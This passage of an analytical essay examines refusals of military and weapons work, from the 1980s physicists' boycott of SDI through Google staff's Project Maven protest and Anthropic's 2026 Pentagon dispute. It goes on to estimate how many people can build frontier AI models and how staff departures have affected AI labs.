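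At an APS meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, went much further and proposed a worldwide strike in which physicists would gradually withdraw their services from everything that contributed to the arms race. Such a strike could have reached the laboratories doing most of the work. The reporter William Sweet wrote that the audience received the idea with "more-or-less friendly tolerance". Refusing had also become harder. An APS official said the Pentagon controlled 73% of federal research and development money, and graduate students complained that they could not find jobs without military funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Defense Department official, had told senators that he was reluctant to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

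### Refusal as testimony

In 1985, James Ionson, the director of SDI's Innovative Science office, told university researchers that their involvement would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this a manipulative attempt to get the university's implicit endorsement and said, "This university will not be so used."

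The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued that every application for SDI money would signal scientific approval to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. Vera Kistiakowsky of MIT similarly predicted in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that if many academics took the grants, officials would present this to Congress as strong university support. On this view, refusing had a political effect even if someone else did the research, because officials could not easily claim the support of a department where three-quarters of the faculty had publicly refused SDI money.

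Shortly before leaving office in April 1988, Ionson was still scornful of SDI's academic critics. Asked whether the government had created his office partly to build support on campuses, he replied, "That's garbage, absolute garbage." This denial is hard to reconcile with what he had told university researchers three years earlier.

As evidence of what physicists believed, the pledge had an obvious weakness: the signers had selected themselves. Some may also have signed to please their colleagues. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, nevertheless urged extreme caution about pressuring fellow researchers in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid a polling firm to interview 549 APS members chosen at random. The results, which Physics Today published, mostly supported the pledge's message:

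- 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, and 29% disagreed.
- 62% opposed deploying such a system, and 23% favored it.
- 83% expected the Soviet Union to find effective countermeasures to a system that worked against current weapons, and 11% did not.
- 77% favored basic laboratory research on SDI, and 21% opposed it.

Most physicists wanted basic research to continue but opposed building the system. A member of Congress who saw only the pledge might have concluded that most wanted the research stopped as well. The pledge was a better guide to their views on whether a shield could protect the population, which two-thirds of those polled thought improbable.

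Supporters of SDI organized too, but their new committee had only about 90 scientists. Opponents had a harder time persuading the public. In January 1985, 62% of Americans polled said a Star Wars system could work, and in November, after the first months of the petition drive, 58% still thought so.

*Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes it as a social movement whose members crossed the boundary between science and politics. This made them easy to accuse of bias. The physicist Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign an earlier anti-SDI statement because he thought scientists should study the evidence before taking sides.

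### The American Physical Society's study

The APS had set out to study that evidence well before the pledge. In November 1983, its council authorized a study of directed energy weapons, which use lasers or particle beams. The Pentagon encouraged the project. One senior official hoped it would unite scientific opinion behind the president's aims, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

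The study group included university professors and staff from military and weapons laboratories, and its members had access to secret information. SDI officials at first considered about half of the group's draft classified, and clearing it took until April 1987. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, was far more specific than a petition could be. Every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered for missile defense. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules in a single pulse but needed at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions depended on physical concepts that still needed testing.

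Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research to know whether the weapons could be effective and survive an attack. They did not conclude that the weapons were impossible, and they did not estimate costs. They considered interceptor rockets only in a supporting role, so their findings did not rule out a simpler defense that relied on rockets.

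Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a more optimistic 70-page paper the next month. In *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*, he challenged the group on ten technical issues, and its chairmen answered each one. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argued that the group had underestimated how quickly the research was advancing.

The pledge showed Congress how many experts were skeptical, and the study explained why. The study depended on cooperation with the program. Physicists could not have examined the weapons so closely if they had refused briefings and security clearances as well as money.

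### How much credit can the boycott bear?

SDI's budget kept growing while physicists were signing the boycott pledge. Congress appropriated $1.4 billion for 1985 and $2.8 billion for 1986. In November 1987, congressional negotiators agreed on $3.9 billion for the fiscal year that had begun in October, although the administration had wanted $5.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*. So for several years, the program's "decline" meant that its budget grew more slowly than the administration wanted.

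Congress was already making large cuts before most of the signatures came in. The administration planned to spend $3.79 billion in 1986, and Congress provided 27% less. Two years later, after the boycott and the APS study, Congress cut the request by 32%. The slightly larger cut could reflect the physicists' arguments, but a tight budget or a bigger request could also explain it. Defense contractors favored the program, and the Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reports that their political committees gave $6 million to congressional supporters of SDI.

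Technical difficulty explains what happened to the program better than the boycott does. A Senate staff report based on interviews with more than 75 people involved in SDI attributed changes in the program to technological failures rather than budget cuts. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1985 that no defense could protect nearly all Americans if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy many cities. Legislators therefore had expert advice about the program's limits without the boycott, though its thousands of signatures may have made that advice harder to ignore.

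The end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason for the most ambitious weapons. According to GAO, directed energy lost priority after the Soviet Union broke up and President George H. W. Bush refocused SDI in 1991. In 1992, about six years after the height of the boycott, Congress ordered most such long-term research moved out of the SDI organization. Technical difficulty probably also made directed energy easier to set aside, since nobody expected a working weapon soon.

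The boycott did almost nothing to slow research by withholding labor. It may have influenced policy, and because Congress funded SDI, a change in policy could also slow the technology. In November 1987, congressional negotiators agreed on a cut of $1.8 billion. If the boycott caused just 1% of that cut, it cost SDI $18 million, about as much as universities had received in the 1985 contracts. No available evidence shows whether it had even that much influence.

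## Google staff and Project Maven: refusal at one company among many

The physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative mostly turned down money for a program run by others. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, a military AI program that their own employer was helping to build, and Google agreed to leave it. The Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers, and in 2026 American forces used its software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day.

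### The letter and the resignations

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's early products were computer-vision models, which find and label objects such as vehicles in images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names Google as an early technology partner. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book about the program, reports that several defense contractors worked on the models and that the military was already using them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

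In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Google to cancel its Maven work and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signers also warned that the contract would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a company meeting.

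About a dozen employees then quit. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On June 1, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would finish its 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Google soon published AI principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The signers had wanted more. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

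Google lost hardly any labor, since only about one signer in 330 resigned. Its managers had more reason to worry about the signers who stayed. If the average salary was $200,000 and replacing each worker cost two years' salary, as in the German study of unexpected deaths, a dozen departures would have cost about $5 million. Losing a tenth of the signers would have cost $160 million, not counting graduates who might have chosen to work elsewhere. Giving up one contract was probably cheaper than risking those losses.

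### Palantir takes over

The data-analysis company Palantir took Google's place, though accounts differ slightly on when. TechForge (2019) reported in December 2019, nine months after Google's contract was due to end, that Palantir had taken up the work. Morris, writing for the defense news site Warrior Maven, dates Palantir's involvement to 2018. If Morris is right, Palantir started before Google had finished, so there may have been no gap in the work.

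Maven's models kept working. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and helicopters attacked it. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more than label drone footage. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map, where a user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the weapons available to hit it, order the strike and watch the result. The system also replaced a great deal of skilled labor. According to CSIS, an Army corps using it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more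 than 2,000.

The program's budget grew quickly. In 2024, Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) said it would extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists an expansion of roughly $100 million later in 2024 and another worth up to $795 million in 2025. By May 2025, Maven had more than 20,000 users. In March 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that it become a "program of record", with a regular place in the defense budget.

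Other governments also bought Maven. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan) reports that NATO completed its purchase in six months, one of the fastest in its history. In November 2026, Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, was the system's largest test. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times as many as American forces could have struck before they had the system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

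### Who was responsible for Minab?

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, and that investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. The Pentagon had not published them by late November.

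People familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the mistake was human. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled over decades. Analysts had failed to recognize new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Albergotti thinks AI would have been less likely to miss them.

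Later reports spread the blame more widely. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the unreleased review also found overreliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

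These explanations are compatible. An outdated database entry is more dangerous when a system helps commanders strike a thousand targets in a day, because reviewers have less time to check each one. But until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much responsibility belongs to the analysts, the commanders or the software's designers.

If Google had stayed, its worried employees, like MacAskill's climate-conscious engineer, might have done a little less harm than their replacements by pressing for better checks. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them." Engineers at a supplier can suggest a safeguard, but they can't make the customer use it or keep its target list up to date.

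### Anthropic's refusal

Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025, nearly seven years after making it. The next big dispute began at another company. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where its model Claude provided the Maven Smart System's language abilities. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran strikes, but Albergotti describes a narrower role, scanning and summarizing documents.

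Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused on February 26.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. On March 6, the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The Pentagon was worried that a supplier might withdraw in the middle of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and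 a senior Pentagon official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Courts split over the designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

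### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the dispute grew, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to keep the limits that Anthropic had defended. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

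This was a better plan than the one in 2018, because it addressed the suppliers who could replace a company that refused. Szilard had tried something similar in 1939, when he needed every leading nuclear laboratory to keep its results secret. But the people who signed the 2026 letter did not run their companies. The letter showed each company's staff where the others stood, without binding anyone who could sign a contract.

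OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon accepted the Pentagon's wording, and Google followed in April. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Legal experts who compared the published parts of the OpenAI and Google contracts found real differences:

| Company | Position on "any lawful use" | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
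|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Wanted to keep its contractual bans |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Seems to have a guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though only part of the contract is public |
| Google | Accepted | The contract describes both uses as ones the models are "not intended for", but does not bind the Pentagon; Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks |

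Nearly 600 Google employees signed a separate letter against their company's deal, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and would keep doing so.

### What the refusals cost the Pentagon

Defenders of the 2018 protest can fairly point out that a refusal can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a program. It might delay the work, make it more expensive or set a norm that other companies follow.

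The evidence that the refusal delayed Maven is weak. Maven's models were in use four months before the staff letter, other contractors were working on them, and Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice. Google's computer-vision researchers were among the best in the world, so Maven may have improved more slowly without them, but nobody has measured this. The program's later growth depended at least as much on software for combining data, Palantir's specialty, as on computer vision.

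The refusal more plausibly raised the Pentagon's costs. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes a 2023 notice in which the Pentagon justified buying Palantir's Maven software without competition. A sole supplier can usually charge more. If a strong rival would have brought the 2024 contract down from $480 million to $400 million, the Pentagon overpaid by $16 million a year over five years. That is hardly enough to make it reconsider a program for which, together with a related system, it requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget. Google also might never have built a rival platform, even if its staff had not objected.

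Anthropic was harder to replace than Google had been. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. The 180-day period ended in early September, but late that month Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. Replacing Claude therefore seems to have taken longer than planned.

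But by June, the government had disclosed in a legal brief that it was using xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. The disclosure came less than four months after Anthropic's refusal, though Grok may not have taken over everything that Claude did. Michael also promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model." When a sole supplier refuses, the customer has a strong reason to find several others, so the next company to refuse will probably have less power than Anthropic did.

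The norm was the protest's most substantial result. For several years Google was wary of defense work, and its published principles gave staff a standard to hold it to. Anthropic's 2025 contract set similar limits, which the Pentagon accepted for about half a year. Google's example may have made such terms easier to ask for, although Anthropic could well have wanted them anyway. By May 2026, however, six large companies had accepted the Pentagon's wording. Google's pledge applied only to Google, and a norm among suppliers limits what a government can buy only if nearly every capable company follows it.

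Google's staff had power over their employer's policy for years, but little or no visible power over the pace of military AI, because Google was one of many possible suppliers.

### Why Google could say no to its staff in 2026

In 2018, Google compared the cost of unhappy employees with the value of a contract. Both sides of that comparison had changed by 2026.

Tech companies had become more able to resist pressure from their staff. The labor organizer JS Tan told Blanc (2026), in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, that tech workers once had strong individual bargaining power because they could easily find other jobs, so employers offered them perks and often tried to live up to their values. When interest rates rose in 2022, companies became less willing to spend heavily on staff, and many laid people off. Tan argues that some employers also used the layoffs to regain control,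 cutting AI ethics teams and other groups they associated with employee unrest. Tan's co-author Clarissa Redwine says organizing fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025.

Google had also made organizing harder. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said that many colleagues did not know about the 2026 contract. The researcher added that automation was reducing headcounts across the industry, which made it harder to resist in the way that had worked in 2018.

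Meanwhile, giving in to employees had become riskier for Google. Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms and lost far more than one contract, because every Pentagon contractor had to stop using its products in defense work. Google could now tell employees that refusing would carry serious legal and business risks, and that competitors had already agreed.

Strikes are also a poor fit for the tech industry. Tan observes that many tech workers are developing future products, so stopping work barely affects current profits. When the New York Times' tech staff struck on the day of the 2024 presidential election, nothing major broke.

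Elite AI researchers are a partial exception to this decline. Companies still compete intensely for the few people who can lead work on frontier models, and they can find another job quickly. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, employees protested and at least one senior member of staff resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that the company would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so staff pressure was not the only reason. At Google DeepMind, the research scientist Alex Turner spent two months trying to prevent the company's deal, but Google signed it.

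## How many people can build a frontier AI model, and what happens when a lab loses them

AI companies compete hard for people who can lead work on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, repeats an estimate a technologist made in conversation that "maybe 100 people in the world" know how to make one, and adds that the number had since grown. If the number were only about 100, a few dozen refusals could disrupt the whole field, as they could have in nuclear physics in 1939.

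### Counting the people

The best public evidence comes from the contributor lists in companies' technical reports. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studies the lists from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the R1 model, and compares them with one from OpenAI.

| Document | People listed | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 report | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
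| DeepSeek R1 report | 194 | 18 "core contributors" |
| DeepSeek's first five papers combined | 223 | 31 who worked on all five |
| OpenAI o1 system card | 265 | Not given |

Not everyone on these lists helped design a model. The V3 list, for example, includes 30 people who labeled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

Roughly a dozen companies had trained a model at or fairly near the frontier by late 2026. If each used as many researchers and engineers as DeepSeek did for V3, about 1,800 people have done this work, and about 200 have led it if each company had 18 core contributors. Both figures are rough, since American teams may be larger and some people have worked for several of these companies. Even so, the estimate of 100 is far too low for the number of people with hands-on experience, though it is believable for the number of project leaders.

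Company headcounts, by contrast, overstate the number of people who can build a frontier model. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and several thousand two years later, but many of them sell products or maintain ordinary software. Headcounts do show how many skilled people a company can attract from elsewhere. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

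Counts of AI researchers by country give an idea of where replacements might come from. The think tank MacroPolo treated authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, as roughly the top fifth of the profession. According to Econlib, MacroPolo found that 29% had earned their first degree in China, 20% in the United States and 18% in Europe. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers that year. At four authors each, that is at most about 5,600 people. Many of them could learn to run a training job on tens of thousands of chips, though that is very different from writing a good paper.

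A fair guess for late 2026 is that a few hundred people have led a near-frontier project, a few thousand have worked on one, and many thousands more have the background to start. But as the European think tank interface puts it, "surprisingly little is known about the people creating these systems."

### DeepSeek's homegrown researchers

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, to trace where DeepSeek's authors had studied and worked. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Only 49 had held an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

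The Hoover Institution (2026) published an update that added two more papers. The number of DeepSeek authors had risen from 223 to 356 in a year, and 53.5% of those with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The total includes everyone who has ever signed one of the papers, even people who have since left, so DeepSeek's workforce probably grew by less than these figures imply. A more stable core of 31 people had worked on all seven papers.

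Zegart and Johnston list a children's hospital and a drug company among the researchers' current employers. They also count DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although his publicly known career has been in China. The catalog probably mixes up the records of some people who share a name. Such mistakes would mostly add foreign affiliations that the researchers never had, so the share who trained entirely in China may be higher than reported.

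More than half of the researchers behind a near-frontier model learned their skills without working in an American laboratory, so American researchers could no longer keep those skills from spreading by refusing to train more foreign colleagues.

Reproducing a known kind of model is easier than extending the frontier, because the team knows the result is possible and can often read roughly how others achieved it, much like the young physicists at Livermore who designed a bomb from published sources. A team at the frontier has to spend heavily to find out which of many plausible ideas will work. According to the Brookings essay, very few people can do this. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines dozens of benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

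That record does not prove that only Americans can extend the frontier, because Chinese companies have had less computing power and might have finished later even with equally good ideas. DeepSeek's researchers have also contributed ideas of their own. Their median citation count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to how quickly the field took up their 2025 work.

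### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but closed models are available only through their developers' services. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

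By other measurements, the followers are further behind. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In computer security, Barry puts open-weight models six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more alarmed. It reports that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that five months earlier had seemed too dangerous to release.

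The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public test data and eight to ten months behind on those with private test data. Developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so public scores probably understate the gap. The leading companies also have private models that none of these comparisons include.

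The gap between open-source AI and the frontier has narrowed, at least on public tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly ten months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and at about two to three and a half months for recent releases.

These figures give a first estimate of how long a refusal across the whole American industry could delay AI development. If every American frontier company stopped work and the Chinese companies, three months behind, carried on at the same speed, each new capability would arrive three months late. But the Chinese companies might slow down once they had nobody to follow. If they reached today's frontier in three months and then moved at half the Americans' speed, a capability that the Americans would have reached in six months would take 15 months, a delay of nine.

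A refusal at one American company would do much less. In August 2026, models from three American companies were almost level on a widely used index, with scores of 61 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 62 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

### How the knowledge travels

Research papers are the oldest way for knowledge to reach competitors, and DeepSeek, for example, has revealed a lot in its papers. A competitor who reads one learns which methods worked and can skip some of the failures. But papers leave out much of the practical skill, such as noticing that a training run is going wrong and rescuing it.

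Open weights let outsiders run, modify and study a finished model, but do not give them the method for making the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the data and code. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 are fully open-source, so newcomers can use them to practice the whole process of building a model.

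People who change jobs take with them tacit knowledge that papers and weights omit, including which promising ideas failed. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. According to Axios, the leading companies draw on "the same small pool of researchers." Some job changes lead to lawsuits. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job applicants.

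Companies can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer sends a model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. American companies do this openly with their own models to make smaller versions. But the White House and three American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling other companies' models on a huge scale without permission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which supports the accusation. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the council, says that distillation replaces a large part, but not all, of the training process. A developer still needs a capable base model and many advanced chips.

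Researchers who refuse to work can withhold their own unpublished skill, but they cannot recall papers and weights that are already public. Distillation, by contrast, depends on a continuing supply of better models to copy. If the leading companies stopped improving their models, their followers would soon have extracted most of what they could from the existing ones. This is the best reason to think the followers would slow down, though nobody knows by how much. If the House committee is right that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, the slowdown could be substantial.

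### When a lab loses its leading people

Departures from AI companies offer a more direct test, but benchmarks can detect only severe losses. Since September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. If departures slowed a company's progress by 10% for a year, its models would end up 1.4 points lower, or about five weeks behind. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 model spans 3.2 points. An unchanged benchmark position is therefore good evidence that a company did not collapse, but the company may still have lost several weeks of progress.

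In late 2020 and early 2021, several senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on its GPT-3 model. OpenAI had taken about 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but took nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The departures may have contributed to the longer gap, but GPT-4 also needed far more computing power, and OpenAI spent months testing and adjusting it after training finished in August 2022.

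The departure of Anthropic's founders may have delayed OpenAI, but it probably sped up the field by creating a second leading laboratory, which large investors supplied with money and computing power. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and in December 2026 it had the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Meta in 2023, when researchers left to help found the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis writes that, despite this "exodus", Meta's AI laboratory shipped Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier. Meta released it in July, and Mistral had released its own model by September.

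OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024, its co-founder John Schulman in August, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in September. Only some of that year's departures were protests. That September, OpenAI still released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models led Epoch's index, and the frontier began to advance more than twice as fast as it had with earlier kinds of model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025, but OpenAI's o3 regained it about two weeks later.

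This is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI could manage without its senior researchers, because OpenAI had begun the research behind the reasoning models before they left and was still using their work. In academic biology, the damage from a star scientist's death became clear only after three or four years. Anthropic's lead in late 2026 could be partly a delayed effect of these departures, or it could have happened anyway.

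**Meta's hiring campaign.** Meta entered 2025 in a weak position. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models includes no Meta model between Llama 3.1, in July 2024, and the summer of 2026, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new group under Alexandr Wang and tried to fill it with its rivals' best researchers. Several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was a large improvement on Llama 4, but it did not put Meta in the lead.

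OpenAI lost several researchers to Meta's hiring campaign and still released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. The recruits alone are unlikely to explain Meta's improvement, because Meta was greatly increasing its spending on chips at the same time. If a few people were all that separated the leaders from everyone else, the campaign should have helped Meta more and hurt the companies it hired from.

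Elon Musk's company xAI has reportedly lost all 11 of its other co-founders, the last two in March 2026 (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). One of those two, Manuel Kroiss, led pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The head of the reasoning team had left in February. Musk said in March that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that its coding tools did not work. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the company's biggest project had stalled.

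The Next Web concluded that "no amount of capital can rebuild a research culture" after its creators have gone. Whatever had happened to xAI's research culture, the company was still competitive less than five months later. By then renamed SpaceXAI, it released Grok 4.6 only a month after its previous flagship model, and came within a point of the leading score.

Computing power is the most obvious explanation. The company had a cluster of more than 200,000 advanced chips, and its merger with SpaceX in February gave it access to far more money. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then running Grok. Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX agreed to buy in June, also supplied training data, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built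 with Cursor's help* (2026). The co-founders may deserve some credit too. Musk first mentioned the new base model in late May, two months after Kroiss left, so Kroiss's team may well have prepared it.

The eleven departures also took place over nearly two years. According to Fortune (2026), Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in mid-2024, Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 because of ill health. Successors therefore had time to learn from the people who remained.

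Most of the people in these cases went on working in AI, so their departures don't test what would happen if leading researchers refused to do the work at any company. A company that loses its researchers can normally hire from other companies, but a refusal at every company at once would make that harder. Each company would have to promote less experienced people and rely more on computing power to make up for the loss.

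### What very high pay shows

The Brookings essay mentions standout researchers earning $5 million or more a year in early 2025. By March 2026, The Next Web was reporting Meta offers of up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Companies would not pay this much if they could easily find equally good people for less. But a company can have good reasons to pay someone that much even if their absence would barely slow the technology.

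Much of a researcher's value comes from the computing power they work with. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on chips, and one researcher finds ways to get 1% more out of them. That is worth $100 million a year, so the company still gains after paying the researcher a salary of $75 million. If the researcher quits and nobody else finds the same improvements, the company gets about 1% less from its chips. Even if progress depended entirely on those chips, the company would lose less than four days of progress a year.

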